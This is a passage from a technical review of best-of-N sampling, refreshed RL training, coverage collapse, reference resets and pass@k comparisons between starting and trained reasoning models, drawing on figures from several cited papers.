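The ceiling tends to be lowest on prompts that need a large N. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports that when human experts checked accepted responses, a larger share were false on prompts that had needed more samples before one passed.

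Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured how far resampling can improve results for programs. They took programs that passed a benchmark's unit tests and checked them against a much larger set. Weaker models wrote more programs that passed the first set but failed the second. Some of these models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, however many samples they drew. When false passes were penalized, the best number of attempts was often below 10, and sometimes zero. Formal proofs don't have this limit, because a proof checker has no false positives.

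Errors in the reward also affect weighted fine-tuning, where a low β magnifies them. Suppose the rare errors in the example score 1.2 and correct responses score 1. At β = 0.1, each error gets e² (about 7.4) times the weight of a correct response, and errors make up 42 percent of the target's high-scoring responses. At β = 0.05, they make up 85 percent. These shares don't grow with N as they do in best-of-N, but a larger batch is more likely to include the errors.

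### How well best-of-N can do

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* analyses learned rewards by assuming that the reward model has a mean squared error of v on responses from the reference policy. It compares each algorithm with a good policy, π_c, and measures coverage by C₂, calculated for π_c instead of π*. For rewards between 0 and 1, it proves the following, up to constants and logarithmic factors:

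- For any algorithm, however many samples it draws, there are problems on which it falls short of π_c by at least √(C₂ v).
- Best-of-N falls short by at most C₂/N + √(Nv). With the best choice of N, this is (C₂ v)^(1/3), which is larger than √(C₂ v) when C₂ v is below 1.
- For every N, there are problems with good coverage on which best-of-N falls short by at least v^(1/3), so better tuning can't close the gap.

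The term √(Nv) accounts for rare errors. Best-of-N makes no response more than N times as likely as it is under the reference policy, so the second moment of its own density ratio is at most N. The average error on the responses it returns is then at most √(Nv), by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. In the running example, the responses that score just above 1 but should score 0 give a v of only about 0.0001, but at N = 2,400 the bound on the average error is still 0.49.

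The gap between best-of-N and the best algorithm comes from policies π_c that make a few responses far more likely than the reference policy does. If no response is more than C_max times as likely under π_c as under the reference policy, best-of-N with a well-chosen N falls short of π_c by only about √(C_max v). If the true reward is 0 or 1 and π_c is the reference policy conditioned on success, C_max and C₂ both equal 1/p, so best-of-N is close to optimal.

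For other cases, the paper offers an algorithm called InferenceTimePessimism. It accepts responses with a probability that rises linearly with their score above a threshold, and a separate setting limits how much more likely any response can become. Its guarantee of √(C₂ v) doesn't weaken as N grows. In tests with the model Phi-3-Mini and 8,192 samples per problem, best-of-N with a small reward model lowered accuracy on grade-school mathematics to 5.6 percent below the reference policy's, while the new algorithm, with its setting tuned, was 0.9 percent above it. With the largest reward model, best-of-N gained 13.1 percent and the new algorithm gained 12.4 percent, so the choice of reward model mattered more than the choice of algorithm.

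Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, saw the same rise and fall with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, whose accuracy on grade-school mathematics peaked at 79.3 percent and fell to 71.5 percent at N = 512. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses, and subtracted its prediction error from the score as a penalty on unusual responses. This raised accuracy at N = 512 to 81.1 percent. On a set of harder reasoning tasks, accuracy at N = 512 was 1.7 percent with the reward model alone, 11.0 percent with the reward model and the penalty, and 22.1 percent with the penalty alone. The reward model lowered accuracy on these tasks, and picking the most typical response worked better, though that does not help when the correct response is itself unusual.

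#### A different measure of success

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, argue that these assumptions suit 0/1 rewards better than open-ended tasks. Developers usually train reward models on comparisons, and best-of-N uses only the ranking, so doubling every score changes the squared error but not the response it returns. They measure success by win rate, the chance that a response beats a random one from the reference policy, with ties counting half. They measure the reward model's error, d, by how often it disagrees with the true ranking of two random reference responses. Coverage becomes

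E_M = the average of max(π_c/π_ref − M, 0) over reference samples,

which is never more than the coverage profile at M.

Up to constants, best-of-N's win rate then falls short of π_c's by at most N d log(1/d) + E_M, with M = N/log(1/d). Sriraman and Block also prove that for any algorithm there are problems on which the shortfall is at least on the order of the minimum of M d + E_M over M. So best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. The two papers' results are compatible because they use different measures of success and of error. The results agree for 0/1 rewards, where win rate and average reward are equivalent, and in both papers too large an N does harm.

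Sriraman and Block remove that harm by drawing N responses and returning a random one from the top N/M by score. The shortfall is then at most of the order of E_M + M d + 1/N, so for a fixed M, increasing N only tightens the bound. In the example where errors outrank correct responses, M = 909 selects from the top 0.11 percent, and success approaches 90.9 percent as N grows, compared with best-of-N's peak of 71.5 percent. But M now has to be tuned instead of N. At M = 100, success approaches 10 percent because most of the selected responses are ordinary failures. At M = 10,000, it approaches zero because all of them are errors. The best M is 1/(p + q), so choosing it still requires a good estimate of p.

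*Best-of-Majority* (2025) discards infrequent answers before using the reward. It lets the system submit k responses and counts only the best one, so the unavoidable loss from the reward model's average error shrinks in proportion to 1/√k. In the running example, if the correct responses share one answer, a frequency threshold between 0.0001 and 0.001 would keep that answer and discard the errors. A threshold above 0.001 would usually discard the correct answer too.

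A rare success also adds little to win rate when rewards take many values. With an accurate reward model and no ties, the best of N responses beats a new one with probability N/(N + 1), which is 99 percent for N = 99. A response from the top 0.1 percent can add at most one percentage point, even if it is a complete proof and all the others are partial attempts. About 91 percent of batches of 99 would contain no response from that top 0.1 percent.

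## Sampling again from the improved model

The sample sizes so far assume that every response comes from one fixed reference policy. A developer can instead train on a small batch, draw the next batch from the trained model, and repeat. This procedure, called refresh, means the data for a prompt are no longer limited to the N stored responses. If each round of training makes correct responses more likely, refresh can greatly reduce the number of samples needed.

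### The policy after K rounds

Suppose that each round of training moves the model exactly to its Boltzmann target, and that this policy becomes the reference for the next round. Every round then multiplies each response's probability by exp(r/β) and renormalises. Starting from π₀, the policy after K rounds is

π_K(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(K r(x, y)/β) / Z_K(x),

where Z_K(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. As Shu and colleagues point out, this is the original model's Boltzmann target at a coefficient of β/K. Four rounds at β = 0.5 end at the same policy as one round at β = 0.125.

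With a 0/1 reward, each round multiplies the odds p/(1 − p) by exp(1/β), which is 7.39 at β = 0.5. In the running example, four rounds of 250 samples go as follows:

| Round | p when sampling | Expected correct responses | Chance of no correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.25 | 77.9% |
| 2 | 0.0073 | 1.8 | 15.8% |
| 3 | 0.052 | 13 | 0.0002% |
| 4 | 0.288 | 72 | practically 0 |

The four refreshed batches contain 87 correct responses on average, compared with one in a single batch of 1,000 from the original model. The chance that none of the four batches contains a correct response is negligible.

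Shu and colleagues prove the general version. Take a set of responses whose rewards all exceed every other response's reward by at least some gap g, and let p_k be the set's probability after k rounds. K exact rounds of N samples hit the set with probability

1 − (1 − p₀)^N × (1 − p₁)^N × … × (1 − p_{K−1})^N,

which is at least the one-shot probability, 1 − (1 − p₀)^(KN). The proof is that exact updates never lower p, so no factor exceeds (1 − p₀)^N. The gap determines the speed, since the odds grow by a factor of at least exp(g/β) per round. If p₀ = 0, every later p is also 0, because multiplying zero by exp(r/β) leaves it at zero.

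Small steps also keep the weights even. If we reach β = 0.125 in one step, the weights have a second moment C₂ of 561, so 1,000 samples would have an effective size of 1.8. In the four-round version, C₂ never exceeds 2.2, and each batch of 250 has an effective size of at least 117. The first batch has the largest effective size, 240, even though it usually contains no correct response.

Sampling again from the improved model also amplifies the effect of errors in the reward. Ten exact rounds at β = 0.5 are equivalent to one round at β = 0.05, where rare errors that score 1.2 make up 85 percent of the high-scoring responses.

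### The first hit

The exact update averages over every response the model could give, including those not sampled, so it raises p from 0.001 to 0.0073 after the first round whether or not the batch contained a correct response. A real training run has only the 250 sampled responses, and there is a 78 percent chance that all of them are wrong.

The problem is clearer when p is smaller. If p = 10^-9 and β = 0.5, exact refresh is almost certain to hit the set within ten rounds of 250 samples, whereas a one-shot search would need three billion samples for a 95 percent chance. But the first batch misses 99.99997 percent of the time, and so does any later batch from a model that has learned nothing. The calculation therefore assumes that the model can shift toward correct responses before any have been sampled.

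The effect of an all-wrong batch depends on the training method. The comparison below assumes one isolated prompt, a 0/1 reward and no generalisation between responses. A REINFORCE or GRPO step without a KL penalty leaves the model unchanged, so each response in the next batch has the same probability p of being correct. Exact weighted fine-tuning on the stored batch is worse, because it gives correct responses zero probability and no later round can sample them.

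| After an all-wrong batch, the model | Chance that 4 × 250 samples contain no correct response |
|---|---|
| moves to the exact target | practically 0 |
| stays the same | 36.8% |
| fits the stored batch exactly | 77.9% |

In the second case, refresh is no better than one-shot sampling until the first success. In the third, it is much worse, because only the first 250 samples could have produced a success.

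Averaged over many possible first batches, the fitted policy is correct with probability 0.0072, almost the same as the 0.0073 for the exact update. But that average combines a probability of 0 in 78 percent of cases with probabilities of 0.029 or more in the rest. The population calculation uses only the mean, which is a problem because the next round's success does not depend linearly on p, since a policy with p = 0 stays at 0.

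Shu and colleagues do allow for inexact training. Let η_k be the total variation distance between the model that draws a given batch and the exact policy after k rounds, meaning the largest difference between the probabilities that the two give to any set of responses. With a 0/1 reward, the chance of at least one hit is then at least

1 − exp(−N × the sum of max(p_k − η_k, 0) over the K rounds).

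If the model does not change after the first batch, its distance from the exact policy is 0.0063. This equals the entire predicted gain, so the bound falls back to about the one-shot figure. If the model no longer produces the correct responses, the distance is at least 0.0073, and the second round adds nothing to the bound.

The bound is therefore sound, but in the early rounds it requires errors smaller than the p that training is meant to raise. Shu and colleagues suggest controlling η_k through the KL divergence from the exact policy to the trained one, since η_k is at most the square root of half that divergence. This guarantees a gain in the second round only if the divergence is below 0.00008 nats over the whole response. Training on 250 failures from an isolated prompt cannot reliably get it that low.

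The simplest remedy is to keep sampling from the original model until the first success, which takes 1/p draws on average, and then sample from the improved model. The improved model can produce the many further successes that training needs in far fewer draws than the original model would take.

Graded rewards can reduce the number of samples needed to find the first full solution. Suppose a solution has two steps, the model gets each right 3 percent of the time, and the verifier gives half credit for the first step alone. Then p, the chance that a sample is a full solution, is 0.0009, and a 95 percent chance of finding one takes 3,328 samples from the original model. But 250 samples almost always include some with a correct first step. If training on those raises the first step's success rate to 90 percent without changing the second's, p rises to 0.027, and the next 250 samples contain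 a full solution 99.9 percent of the time. This works only if the model can learn the first step separately from the second. If training only made each half-correct response more likely as a whole, full solutions would not become more likely.

Training on other prompts can also raise p before the first hit, if what the model learns there carries over.

### One-shot and refreshed training compared

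Shu and colleagues compared the two approaches on GSM8K and on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. The one-shot models trained throughout on a fixed set of responses from the original model, with 8 per problem for mathematics and 16 for programming. The refreshed models used new responses from the improved model. The table gives the percentage accuracy of each method's best checkpoint:

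| Test | Model | Before training | GRPO | One-shot | Refreshed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen3-0.6B | 48.29 | 53.17 | 54.44 | 55.46 |
| GSM8K | Qwen3-8B | 87.72 | 90.01 | 90.67 | 91.69 |
| GSM8K | Qwen3.5-9B | 92.03 | 93.81 | 95.12 | 96.39 |
| HumanEval | Qwen3.5-9B | 89.39 | 90.75 | 92.39 | 94.13 |

Refresh scored higher in all four comparisons, by 1.0 to 1.7 points. The learning curves also differ as the theory would suggest. On GSM8K, the one-shot 9B model peaked at 95.12 percent after 16,000 steps and fell to 92.04 by step 24,000, almost where it had started. The refreshed model peaked at 96.39 and ended at 94.37. The smallest model shows a similar pattern, peaking at step 5,000 with one-shot training and at step 8,000 with refresh.

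However, the differences are small relative to the noise, and each result comes from a single run. The standard error is about 0.8 points for a score near 91 percent on GSM8K's 1,319 test problems, and about 2 points for a score of 93 percent on HumanEval. Taking the best of about ten checkpoints also adds some upward bias to every column. A separate one-shot run of the 0.6B model on a single GPU peaked at 52.92 percent, which is 1.5 points below the one-shot result in the table. This gap is larger than the 1.0 points that refresh added for this model.

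The refreshed runs also drew extra responses, so the budgets differed, and Shu and colleagues call the learning curves suggestive for this reason. The experiments also provide little evidence about the first-hit problem, because the logs don't record which prompts had a correct response. Three of the four starting scores are near 90 percent, so most training prompts probably had a correct response in the first batch. GRPO, which samples from the current model at every step, did worse than one-shot training in all four rows, so fresh samples can't be all that matters.

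### Coverage collapse

Even after correct responses have appeared, sampling again from the improved model depends on the model continuing to produce them. Huang and colleagues prove that REINFORCE can cause coverage collapse, in which the best response becomes exponentially rare while the average reward rises. Their proof uses exact gradients, so unlucky batches do not cause this collapse.

The proof uses a single prompt and a model with a separate adjustable score for each response. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities. For a target accuracy of ε = 0.01, the problem looks like this:

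| Response | Reward | Initial probability |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 1/6 |
| Second best | 0.97 | 1/3 |
| 100 wrong responses | 0 | 1/2 in total |

The original model is good. Its response coverage C is 6, and 17 samples have a 95 percent chance of including the best response.

With no KL penalty, each REINFORCE step changes a response's score by

α × π(y) × (r(y) − average reward),

where α is the learning rate. The factor π(y) appears because the model learns about a response in proportion to how often it produces it. The average reward starts at 0.49, so the first step raises the best response's score by 0.085α and the second-best response's by 0.16α. Each wrong response is so rare that its score falls by only about 0.0025α.

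The second-best response therefore pulls ahead, and its probability grows faster as it becomes more common. It takes probability from the wrong responses, which raises the average reward, and eventually from the best response too. When the average approaches 0.97, the best response is only about 0.03 better than average, and this small advantage is multiplied by a probability that has become tiny. Training then plateaus until the best response slowly recovers.

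Huang and colleagues state the result for any ε up to 1/64, with a gap of 3ε between the two good responses. It covers a KL penalty to the original model of any strength, including none, and any learning rate up to 1/5. If the policy reaches an average reward within ε of the best and stays there, then at some earlier step its response coverage was of the order of

exp(1/(4√ε)),

and the number of steps is at least exp(1/(4√ε))/(630 α √ε). Throughout the collapse, the average reward rises at every step.

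At the largest learning rate, the bound rises from less than one step for ε = 0.01 to 681 steps for ε = 0.001 and 57 billion for ε = 0.0001. Without a penalty, a stronger bound applies, which gives about 4 × 10^25 steps at ε = 0.001. The theorem shows that collapse can be catastrophic when the developer needs the last thousandth of the reward, but not that ordinary runs collapse this badly.

Whether p falls also depends on how one defines success. With γ = 0.03, the near-optimal set in the example contains both good responses, and its probability rises during the collapse. For one prompt with a 0/1 reward, p equals the average reward, so p can't fall while the reward rises. The risk of this is greatest when nearly perfect responses are common but only a perfect one counts as success, as when a program must pass every test. With several prompts, the average reward can also rise while p falls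 on some of them.

#### Why a penalty to the original model fails

A KL penalty ought to help, since it discourages the policy from abandoning responses that the original model gave often. In effect, it changes a response's reward to

r(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)),

so a response that has lost probability gets a bonus. Halving its probability adds β log 2.

The bonus has to be small, because a strong penalty would also hold the policy back from the best response. In the example, β must be at most 0.0216 for the optimal policy's average reward to be within 0.01 of the best reward. At β = 1, that average is only 0.71. With β at 0.0216, halving the best response's probability gives it a bonus of 0.015, and a thousandfold fall gives it 0.15. The step size still contains the factor π(y), so by the time the bonus is large, the model almost never produces the response it applies to.

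### Resetting the reference

Huang and colleagues show that a strong penalty works if the model it is measured against is updated during training. Their method first penalizes moving away from the original model. After a number of steps, a reference reset replaces the original model in the penalty with the current one, and training continues with the same β. A method can use a reset without a refresh, or a refresh without a reset, because a refresh changes only which model supplies the samples.

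If training solves each stage exactly, the policies follow the K-round formula above. The best responses always get the largest multiplier, so their probability never falls. Their reward then approaches the maximum at a rate that depends only weakly on p. To see this for one prompt, let π† be the original policy restricted to the best responses. One stage reduces KL(π† ‖ π_k) by

(max r)/β − log Z_k,

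where Z_k is the average of exp(r/β) under π_k. Now β log Z_k equals the next policy's average reward minus its penalty, so it is at most that reward. Each stage's shortfall in reward is therefore at most β times the fall in the divergence. Adding up K stages, the shortfalls total at most β KL(π† ‖ π₀), which is β log(1/p). They never increase from one stage to the next, so the last is at most

β log(1/p)/K.

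In the example with p = 1/6 and β = 1, 180 stages are enough to get within 0.01 of the best reward.

Actual training solves each stage only approximately. Huang and colleagues prove that nearly the same rate holds if the KL divergence from each new policy to its exact target is at most 1/(64 C K² log(eK)), with C measured on the original model. On most prompts, every policy in the sequence then produces a best response at least half as often as the original did. The tolerance has to shrink as C grows. A policy that never produces the best responses can be as little as about p nats from its target, so a tolerance above p would allow training to lose those responses, which the method is supposed to prevent. For C = 6, β = 1 and a final error of 0.01, the tolerance is about 6 × 10^-9 nats per stage.

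That condition is demanding. Huang and colleagues give a full proof that practical-looking algorithms can meet it, but only for fixed-feature models like those Foster and colleagues analysed, with a reward that is a weighted sum of the same features. In that setting, a version of the common PPO algorithm with resets and no clipping needs a number of samples that grows in proportion to C/ε³, apart from other factors. Resets avoid the exponential sample requirement caused by collapse, but the number of samples in this guarantee still grows roughly in proportion to 1/p when successes are rare. The lower bound of Foster and colleagues, which also covers sampling from improved models, implies that this growth is unavoidable for some problems.

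A demonstration with exact gradients on an easier version of the collapse problem shows that resets can shorten training considerably. The rewards were 1, 0.8 and 0, and the original model gave the best response with probability 1/16. REINFORCE with a fixed anchor and β = 0.042 took 7,364 steps to first reach an average reward of 0.99. With β = 1.28, it took 2,911 steps with a reset every 100 steps and 520 with a reset every 10. At the higher β, halving a response's probability gives it a bonus of 0.89 instead of 0.03, so its probability is pulled back strongly while the response is still common enough to benefit.

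#### Resets in practice

Some developers had adopted resets before this theory existed. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that a KL penalty helped keep a reasoning model's outputs varied over long training, but the penalty gradually came to dominate the loss and the policy nearly stopped changing. The researchers periodically replaced the reference with a recent copy of the model and reset the optimiser's state, which let training continue. Moonshot's Kimi models have resets built into their training objective. The objective fits β log(π/π_k) to each response's reward minus the average reward, where π_k is always the latest policy.

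If every stage reaches its optimum, resetting the anchor should have the same effect as gradually weakening the penalty, since K stages at β lead to the same target as one stage at β/K. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tested this by keeping the original anchor and dividing β by the stage number. This schedule did notably better than a constant β but did not match resets. The paper attributes the difference to the path taken in training, because a reset keeps the policy near the good region found in the previous stage, while a weak penalty toward a distant anchor lets it drift away. This fits the account of collapse, although the experiment used learned rewards and did not measure the probability of the best responses.

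The best interval between resets is less clear. In the demonstration by Huang and colleagues, resetting every 10 steps was over five times as fast as resetting every 100. But when the gradient-regularisation researchers trained a billion-parameter summarisation model for 1,500 steps, longer intervals gave more true reward for the same divergence. Sampled gradients and an imperfect reward model may explain the difference, because resetting after a few noisy steps builds their errors into the new anchor. Huang and colleagues recommend solving each stage fairly accurately before moving on, and note that common recipes take only one to four gradient steps per batch.

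## What large sampling budgets show about trained reasoning models

Reinforcement learning with a verifier usually raises a model's accuracy on a single attempt. The trained model may succeed more often on questions that the starting model solved only occasionally, or it may solve questions on which the starting model practically never succeeded. Researchers distinguish these possibilities by giving both models hundreds or thousands of attempts per question and comparing their pass@k. This tests the sampling argument only indirectly, because the test questions mostly differ from the training questions and a model's gains and losses on them come from generalisation.

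### The pass@k dispute

Yue, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that trained models solved more questions than their starting models when each had a few attempts per question, but fewer when each had hundreds. On two mathematics benchmarks, with up to 1,024 attempts, at most 1 percent of the questions were solved only by the trained model. They concluded that this kind of training does not give a model reasoning abilities that the starting model lacks.

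Two replies followed within months. The ProRL paper reported that a model trained for unusually long solved questions its starting model could not. Wen, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, objected that a correct answer can come from wrong reasoning. They proposed CoT-Pass@K, which counts a response only if its reasoning and answer are both correct, and argued that training does improve reasoning by this measure.

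Lucky answers affect pass rates at large k. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are integers from 0 to 999. If a model guessed at random in a tenth of its responses, 8,192 attempts would include a correct guess 56 percent of the time. Lucky guesses are even more likely on multiple-choice questions. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-14B-Base 1,024 attempts at each question of a science exam with four options, and it solved them all, as a random guesser would. For this reason, *Primitives and Paths* (2026) warns against treating pass rates at large k as a perfect measure of reasoning. Lucky guesses favour starting models, because their answers tend to be more varied.

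Results on CoT-Pass@K are still inconclusive. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) found large gains when the prompt template suppressed the models' thinking, and attributed most of them to training undoing that suppression. When the starting model could also think at length, the gains on 50 hard questions could not be distinguished from noise. On a broader set of difficult problems, training raised pass@1 by 7.2 points but changed pass@256 by at most 0.4 points.

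### Questions gained and lost

Total pass@k can hide changes in which questions a model solves, so Wu and colleagues (July 2025, since revised) compared the starting and trained models question by question. A question is preserved if both models produce at least one verified answer, gained if only the trained model does, and lost if only the starting model does. Neither model solves the rest. Wu and colleagues call the set of questions that a model solves at least once its empirical support.

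The test questions cover mathematics, science, programming, logic, language and factual recall. The 1.5B and 7B text models had 8,192 attempts at each mathematics question and 2,048 at each of the others. The two 14B models had half as many. OLMo had 256 attempts and the vision-language model OVR had 8,192, and both were tested only on mathematics.

| Trained model | Preserved | Gained | Lost | Never solved |
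|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |
| OVR-7B | 781 | 3 | 4 | 516 |

ProRL-1.5B-v2 still solved 93 percent of the questions that its starting model could solve, and only 2 percent of the questions it solved were ones the starting model could not solve. In mathematics, it gained 9 questions and lost 62.

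The sampling argument predicts few gains, but it doesn't predict losses. An exact Boltzmann update with a 0/1 reward never lowers p on any question, so losses must come from the ways real training differs from that update. The sampler may also contribute, because both models used top-p at 0.95 and training can make a question unsolvable by pushing one necessary token out of the sampled range.

The number of questions a model can no longer solve can grow as training continues. Wu and colleagues trained a 1.5B model for 300 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and tested it with 256 attempts per question. At step 30, it solved 13 olympiad problems that it hadn't solved before training and failed 22 that it had. At step 300, those numbers were 5 and 61.

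### Where training expanded access

The totals in the table leave out Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles that ProRL used in training. On nine of the fifteen puzzle sets that Wu and colleagues show, ProRL needed far fewer attempts, but the starting model eventually solved everything too. Of the other six sets, ProRL kept an advantage on three and fell behind on three. The table gives the percentage solved for those six and for dice, one of the nine.

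| Puzzle set | Largest budget | Start, 1 attempt | ProRL, 1 attempt | Start, largest budget | ProRL, largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 8,192 | 0 | 18 | 100 | 100 |
| Graph colouring, 20 vertices | 4,096 | 0 | 88 | 90 | 100 |
| One-dimensional ARC | 2,048 | 1 | 4 | 57 | 68 |
| BoxNet | 16,384 | 2 | 10 | 35 | 49 |
| Leg counting | 1,024 | 4 | 28 | 40 | 30 |
| Family relationships | 1,024 | 14 | 84 | 100 | 88 |
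| Power function | 1,024 | 47 | 62 | 100 | 90 |

The trained model's advantage in graph colouring may disappear with more attempts. The starting model went from 41 percent at 1,024 attempts to 90 percent at 4,096, and a few thousand more might have closed the gap. The losses on family relationships are also doubtful evidence about reasoning, because the answers are kinship terms and a model that varies its guesses will eventually hit the right one.

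BoxNet, a task in which the model plans how to move boxes to their targets, gives the best evidence of real expansion. ProRL's lead grew from 11 points at 1,024 attempts to 15 at 16,384. Wu and colleagues used their broader answer extraction on BoxNet too, so these figures already allow for many formatting errors. Cheng and colleagues also found gains on BoxNet in models trained only on mathematics. Qwen3-14B went from 34 to 51 solved puzzles out of 100, and Gemma-3-12B from 16 to 30. On one puzzle, Gemma's successes in 1,024 attempts rose from 0 before training to 749 afterwards. Cheng and colleagues compared a plan from before training with one from after. Both were in the right format, but the earlier plan delivered only one of three boxes.

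### Supervised fine-tuning and DAPO from one model

Wu and colleagues also trained two copies of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DeepMath-103K, a set of mathematics problems with worked solutions. One copy learned to imitate the solutions and the other learned by DAPO. Each then had 256 attempts per test question.

| Benchmark | Fine-tuning: gained | Fine-tuning: lost | DAPO: gained | DAPO: lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
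| AIME 2025 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| AMC 2023 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| MATH500 | 15 | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| Minerva | 28 | 18 | 12 | 34 |
| OlympiadBench | 49 | 25 | 25 | 61 |

On a sixth benchmark, AIME 2024, fine-tuning gained four questions and lost four, while DAPO had a net gain of one. On Minerva, DAPO scored higher than fine-tuning with one attempt (40.8 percent against 36.0) but lower with 256 (55.2 percent against 66.9).

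The starting model's limits are therefore not fixed, since the same model and problems can yield a net gain. But the comparison changes the data as well as the algorithm. In fine-tuning, the model learns from solutions it didn't write, which violates the first premise of the sampling argument. Fine-tuning can also harm performance on other tasks more than reinforcement learning does. Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on mathematics solutions from a larger model, and its single-attempt score on AIME 2024 rose from 14 to 63 percent, compared with 33 percent after reinforcement learning. But its score on a programming benchmark fell from 29 to 19 percent, while reinforcement learning raised it to 35 percent.

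### How much sampling noise can explain

A question labeled "never solved" after 8,192 attempts could still have a success rate per attempt, p, of up to about 0.037 percent. The labels "gained" and "lost" are uncertain too. If p is 1/8,192, a batch of 8,192 attempts has a 63 percent chance of containing a success. With two identical models, one would solve the question and the other would not in 2 × 0.63 × 0.37, or about 47 percent, of comparisons.

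Noise of this kind produces gains and losses equally often when two models are identical. All 48 of ProRL-1.5B-v2's gains could be noise if about 200 of the 3,404 questions had p near 1/N, but noise would then also produce about 48 losses, and the model had 175. If each of the 223 changed questions were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, a split at least this uneven would occur less than once in 10^17 comparisons. For Phi-4-reasoning-plus, which had 16 gains and 23 losses, the corresponding figure is 34 percent. The net loss is also within noise for OLMo and OVR, but it clearly exceeds noise for the other five models.

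The number of successes on each question says more than a yes or no. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, give an exact test. Suppose a question has c correct responses in one batch of 256 and none in the other. If p didn't change, each success was about equally likely to fall in either batch, so the chance that they all fell in that one is

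C(256, c)/C(512, c),

where C(n, c) is the number of ways to choose c items from n. This is 50 percent for one success, 3.1 percent for five and below 1 percent for seven.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B was tested on 976 questions before and after 20 passes of training on a separate mathematics dataset. It gained 38 questions, which had correct responses only after training, and lost 152, which had them only before. Only 3 of the gained questions had five or more correct responses after training, while 32 of the lost ones had five or more before it. Suppose training did not change p, the probability that a response to a given question is correct. The chance of losing a question that had five or more correct responses would then be at most 0.9 percent, reached when p is about 1.1 percent. Even if every question had that p, we would expect only about nine such losses, so some of the 32 are probably real,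 but the 3 strong gains could all be luck.

Testing many checkpoints makes gains look more common. Half of the 265 questions that the starting model missed were solved by at least one of six checkpoints. But the checkpoints had a combined 1,536 attempts per question, while the starting model had 256. The starting model would probably have solved some of those questions with the same number of attempts.

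Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026) show in *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage* that sampling noise can produce most of an apparent difference between models. They trained one vision-language model five times on the same 400 geometry problems, changing only the random seed, and drew 16 responses per test question. Picking the best of the five models for each question seemed to add 11.3 percentage points to the share of questions with a success rate of at least 10 percent. They then shuffled the recorded successes among the models within each question, which removes any real difference between them, and the apparent advantage was still 9.6 points. With 64 new responses per question, the advantage was 5.8 points before shuffling and 4.7 after.

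That study compares trained models with one another, so it doesn't measure noise in comparisons with a starting model. The same shuffle would work for those comparisons, but a negative result would need careful interpretation, because in simulations the tests with 16 responses detected a real advantage of about 5 points only half the time.

### Can training avoid the losses?

Chen, Zheng and colleagues attribute much of the loss to updates on questions that the model already solves. If one of eight responses to a question succeeds, p can be estimated at about 1/8, and at that rate at least one of 256 samples is practically certain to succeed. Further training on that question can't raise pass@256, but it can concentrate the model on a few familiar solutions. Between training passes 5 and 20, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose from 37.3 to 37.7 percent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2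 to 70.6 percent.

They then trained only on questions with no success among the eight responses, using negative rewards for failures. This raised pass@256 above the starting model's level on the harder benchmarks. Many of those questions were solvable with more attempts, since a question with p = 0.05 has a 66 percent chance of yielding no success in eight.

The paper's final method gives most weight to questions with few successes. On OlympiadBench it kept pass@256 at the starting level of 78.5 percent, while ordinary REINFORCE lowered it to 68.7. The tradeoff was a lower pass@1, at 37.1 percent against 39.6 for GRPO. These results are better evidence that developers can avoid losing solvable questions than that they can add many, because the largest gain in pass@256, on AIME 2025, was three questions out of 30.

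### Length limits and apparent gains

A model can fail because it reaches the length limit before answering. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared 20 trained models, from 1.5B to 32B parameters, with starting models that already reasoned at length. With limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, 82 percent of the change in single-attempt accuracy came from whether the models finished within the limit. On the questions where training had helped most at 4,000 tokens, the trained models scored 68 percent and the starting models 44 percent. With 64,000 tokens, the starting models scored 80 percent.

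Yang also examined 144 cases in which only the trained model had solved a physics problem, although the starting model had finished all eight of its attempts. The starting model got 56 more attempts at 121 of these problems and solved 87. Of the remaining 34, 22 were no longer wins for the trained model when the models answered again, 9 differed only in the form of the answer, and 3 remained wins. Two of the 23 cases outside this group of 121 also remained wins, for a total of 5 out of 144. Most of the trained model's gains disappeared with far fewer than thousands of samples.

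### Larger and newer models

The 2026 results are mixed. Cheng and colleagues found that mathematics training reduced Qwen3-14B's AIME 2024 coverage from 27 to 25 of 30 questions at 1,024 attempts per question, but raised its AIME 2025 coverage from 23 to 25. For three of the four questions that changed, the difference was only one to three correct responses each. The fourth question had no correct responses before training and 24 after, which noise can't plausibly explain.

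The changes on programming problems were equally clear in both directions. After training on mathematics and code, the same model gained 12 problems and lost 22. It had solved one of the lost problems in 375 of 1,024 attempts before training, but afterwards every program it wrote for that problem ran out of time. On one of the gained problems, it went from no successes to 74. So training can make a problem much easier even if the starting model failed it a thousand times, although that model's p could still have been as high as 0.29 percent.

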